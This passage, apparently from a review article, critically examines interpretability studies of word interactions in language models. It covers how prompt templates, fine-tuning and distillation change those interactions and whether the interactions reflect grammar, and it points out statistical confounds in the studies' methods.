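Instruction tuning also usually helped, lowering Llama-3-8B's score from 1.655 to 1.473, though OLMoE-7B got slightly worse. Adding worked examples to the prompt made interactions more stable, and most of the gain usually came from the first example. Mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only part of the network, were generally more sensitive than models that use all their parameters. The paper suggests that changing the template may send the same question through different parts of the network.

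Further tests paraphrased and reordered open-ended instructions, and the same four factors affected the results. These tests add to the evidence because changing capital letters is a narrow test of whether a model interprets a prompt the same way when its form changes.

Interactions among only a few words were the most stable, and the four factors improved their stability most. The paper concludes that models represent complex patterns less reliably. But errors also build up in larger AND interactions, which would produce much the same ordering. If a new template changes every masked output by an independent amount of typical size σ, a single-word effect changes by about 1.4σ and an interaction of nine words by about 23σ. The AND-OR optimization may reduce this difference, but it has no step designed to remove it. A fair comparison would measure how much more the large interactions change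 than expected from the changes in the outputs alone.

### What fine-tuning removes and adds

Zhang and colleagues tracked interactions during supervised fine-tuning, in which a model trains on example prompts paired with desired answers. They studied seven combinations of model and dataset, using models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and datasets covering emotion labels, legal reasoning and general instructions. They did all the training with LoRA, which adds small trainable matrices to the network and leaves the original weights fixed.

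They report two stages. Most of the interactions that the model loses disappear within roughly the first 1,000 training steps. The lost interactions mostly involve many words, their positive and negative effects nearly cancel, and almost none of them also occur in a comparison model with a different architecture. The remaining interactions involve fewer words. In most cases, more than half of their total strength comes from interactions that the comparison model also has.

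In the second stage, many new interactions appear. These again involve many words and largely cancel each other out. As they grow, the gap between training loss and test loss widens, which is the usual sign of overfitting. Zhang and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning mainly removes noise and rarely teaches useful new interactions, and that developers could use the change between stages to decide when to stop.

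The timing is the most informative part of this evidence, because the rest depends partly on the definitions. An interaction counts as preserved only if it stays above a threshold throughout training. With a threshold of 0.10, an effect that falls from 0.11 to 0.09 is "removed", while one that falls from 0.50 to 0.12 is "preserved". Strong effects can fall further before crossing the threshold, so the preserved group will contain the strongest interactions even if training weakens every effect in the same proportion. Interactions among large groups of tokens are also less likely to match another model's by chance, so they aren't necessarily noise just because models don't share them.

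Zhang and colleagues also tested how well each type of interaction predicts the correct token on its own. They added up the effects of one type, treated the sum as log-odds, and converted it to a probability. The preserved interactions gave a lower test loss than the removed ones. But effects that cancel add up to about 0, which converts to a probability of about 0.5, while a large positive sum always gives a low loss. The test therefore mostly confirms that the removed effects cancel. It can't show whether they improved predictions when combined with the preserved ones.

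The short first stage may also explain an apparent conflict with Wang and colleagues, who saw no comparable increase in sparsity after ordinary fine-tuning. If training first removes many interactions and later adds others, comparing the model only before and after training could miss both changes. The two papers also used different models and measured sparsity differently, so this explanation would need to be tested with one method on the same models.

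### What distillation passes on

Wang and colleagues tested six methods of distilling a large teacher model into a smaller student. Besides becoming sparser, the students' interactions became more like the teacher's. Wang and colleagues took the strongest 10% of interactions in each model and measured how many groups appeared on both lists:

| Student | Before distillation | After, lowest of six methods | After, highest of six methods |
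|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 0.1 billion parameters | 19.8% | 23.1% | 27.0% |
| OPT, 1.3 billion | 22.0% | 21.5% | 26.5% |
| LLaMA, 7 billion | 21.4% | 21.6% | 31.6% |

The overlap rose in 17 of the 18 cases and fell by half a percentage point in the other, OPT with a method called ImitKD. Even the most successful student shared less than a third of its strongest interactions with its teacher.

The overlaps in the table don't by themselves show that a student and its teacher share meaningful patterns. If each model's masked outputs were independent, normally distributed random numbers, the top AND interactions for a 13-word instruction would still overlap by about 31%, because larger groups of words add up more random terms and would fill the top of both lists. The highest value in the table is 31.6%, and the rest are below 31%. The 10% overlap expected from two random lists is the wrong baseline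 because it ignores this effect of group size.

The rise after distillation is better evidence, but the comparison doesn't include students fine-tuned on the same data without distillation. Without them, it isn't clear how much of the rise comes from imitating the teacher and how much from learning the dataset. The overlap measure also doesn't account for sign, so an interaction can count as a match even if it raises the score in one model and lowers it in the other.

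Wang and colleagues found that distillation mostly suppressed interactions among many words, and that methods which suppressed more of them tended to produce better student models. They then added a penalty on such interactions to the training objective. The penalty improved several distillation methods, on data both similar to and unlike the training set.

This experiment provides stronger evidence than the correlations because it deliberately changes the interactions and measures the effect on performance. It suggests a student can do better with fewer complex interactions. The penalty could also help because it makes the student's output less erratic when words are missing, as many forms of regularization do. Applying a penalty of similar strength to interactions among few words would help separate these explanations.

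### From interacting words to grammar

The four 2026 papers classify interactions by size, sign and number of words, not by grammatical relation, so their results can't show whether a model combines words as grammar does. Lou and colleagues also never mask prepositions in longer prompts, a rule that would exclude "to" in the sentence about the keys.

Earlier studies compared interactions with parse trees, but a model with no knowledge of grammar could show the same correlation. For example, a model might only store a score for each pair of neighbouring words. In "The old dog barks loudly", it would have four interactions: "the" with "old", "old" with "dog", "dog" with "barks", and "barks" with "loudly". The last three of these pairs (75%) also have a direct grammatical link, compared with only one of the six other pairs ("the" with "dog", 17%). The interactions appear to follow the grammar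 only because grammatically related words are often neighbours.

Comparing pairs that are the same number of words apart avoids this problem. The imaginary model would treat the neighbours "the old", which have no direct grammatical link, the same as "old dog". Saphra and Lopez take linear distance into account, as do Singhvi and colleagues, so adjacency alone is a poor explanation of their results. The test on RoBERTa in the previous section ranked each word's interaction with its grammatical parent. A ranking that put neighbours first could also do well on that test, so a high score should be compared with the score from that ranking.

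Matching for distance doesn't remove the influence of word frequency. Hiding a common word such as "the" often has little effect, so its interactions also tend to be small. Rare words may carry more information, and a tokenizer may split them into pieces that interact strongly for reasons unrelated to syntax. If grammatically linked pairs contain more content words than unlinked pairs, they may interact more for this reason alone. An analyst can control for this by matching pairs on the frequency and part of speech of both words, or by including the words' separate effects in a regression.

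Memorized phrases are harder to rule out. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, "laws", "of" and "motion" together add 0.41 to the score of "acceleration". The three words form a grammatical phrase, but also a fixed physics expression that appears many times in any LLM's training data. A model could produce this interaction by recognizing the expression, without representing that "of motion" modifies "laws". The same problem affects the main example in both Tongji papers, "green hand", which is an idiom for a beginner. Comparing models doesn't help, since they may have memorized the same expressions.

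Artificial languages avoid this problem because the researcher decides which sequences the model sees. In the planted bracket language, a bracket's partner can be far away, but the best methods still ranked it first almost every time. This is good evidence that a small network can develop interactions that follow a structural rule, but it doesn't show that an LLM does the same with English.

A more direct test would apply the agreement example to new words. The analyst would measure how much a plural second noun changes the predicted verb in "The key to the cabinets", and compare this with the effect of the same noun as the subject. The analyst would then repeat the measurement with invented nouns, such as "The dax to the blickets", and with longer phrases between subject and verb. Invented nouns do not appear in the training data, so the model cannot have memorized phrases that contain them.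 If "to" still sharply reduces the effect of the second noun, the model is applying a pattern it learned from other words.

A model could produce even that result by following a simpler rule, "ignore any noun after a preposition". This rule gives the right verb in "The key to the cabinets is" but fails in "Near the cabinets are the keys", where the subject comes after the verb. A model following the rule would have no noun before the verb to match, so it would default to the singular. Sentences like this, where the shortcut and the grammar give different verbs, are more informative than a larger set of sentences where both give the same verb.
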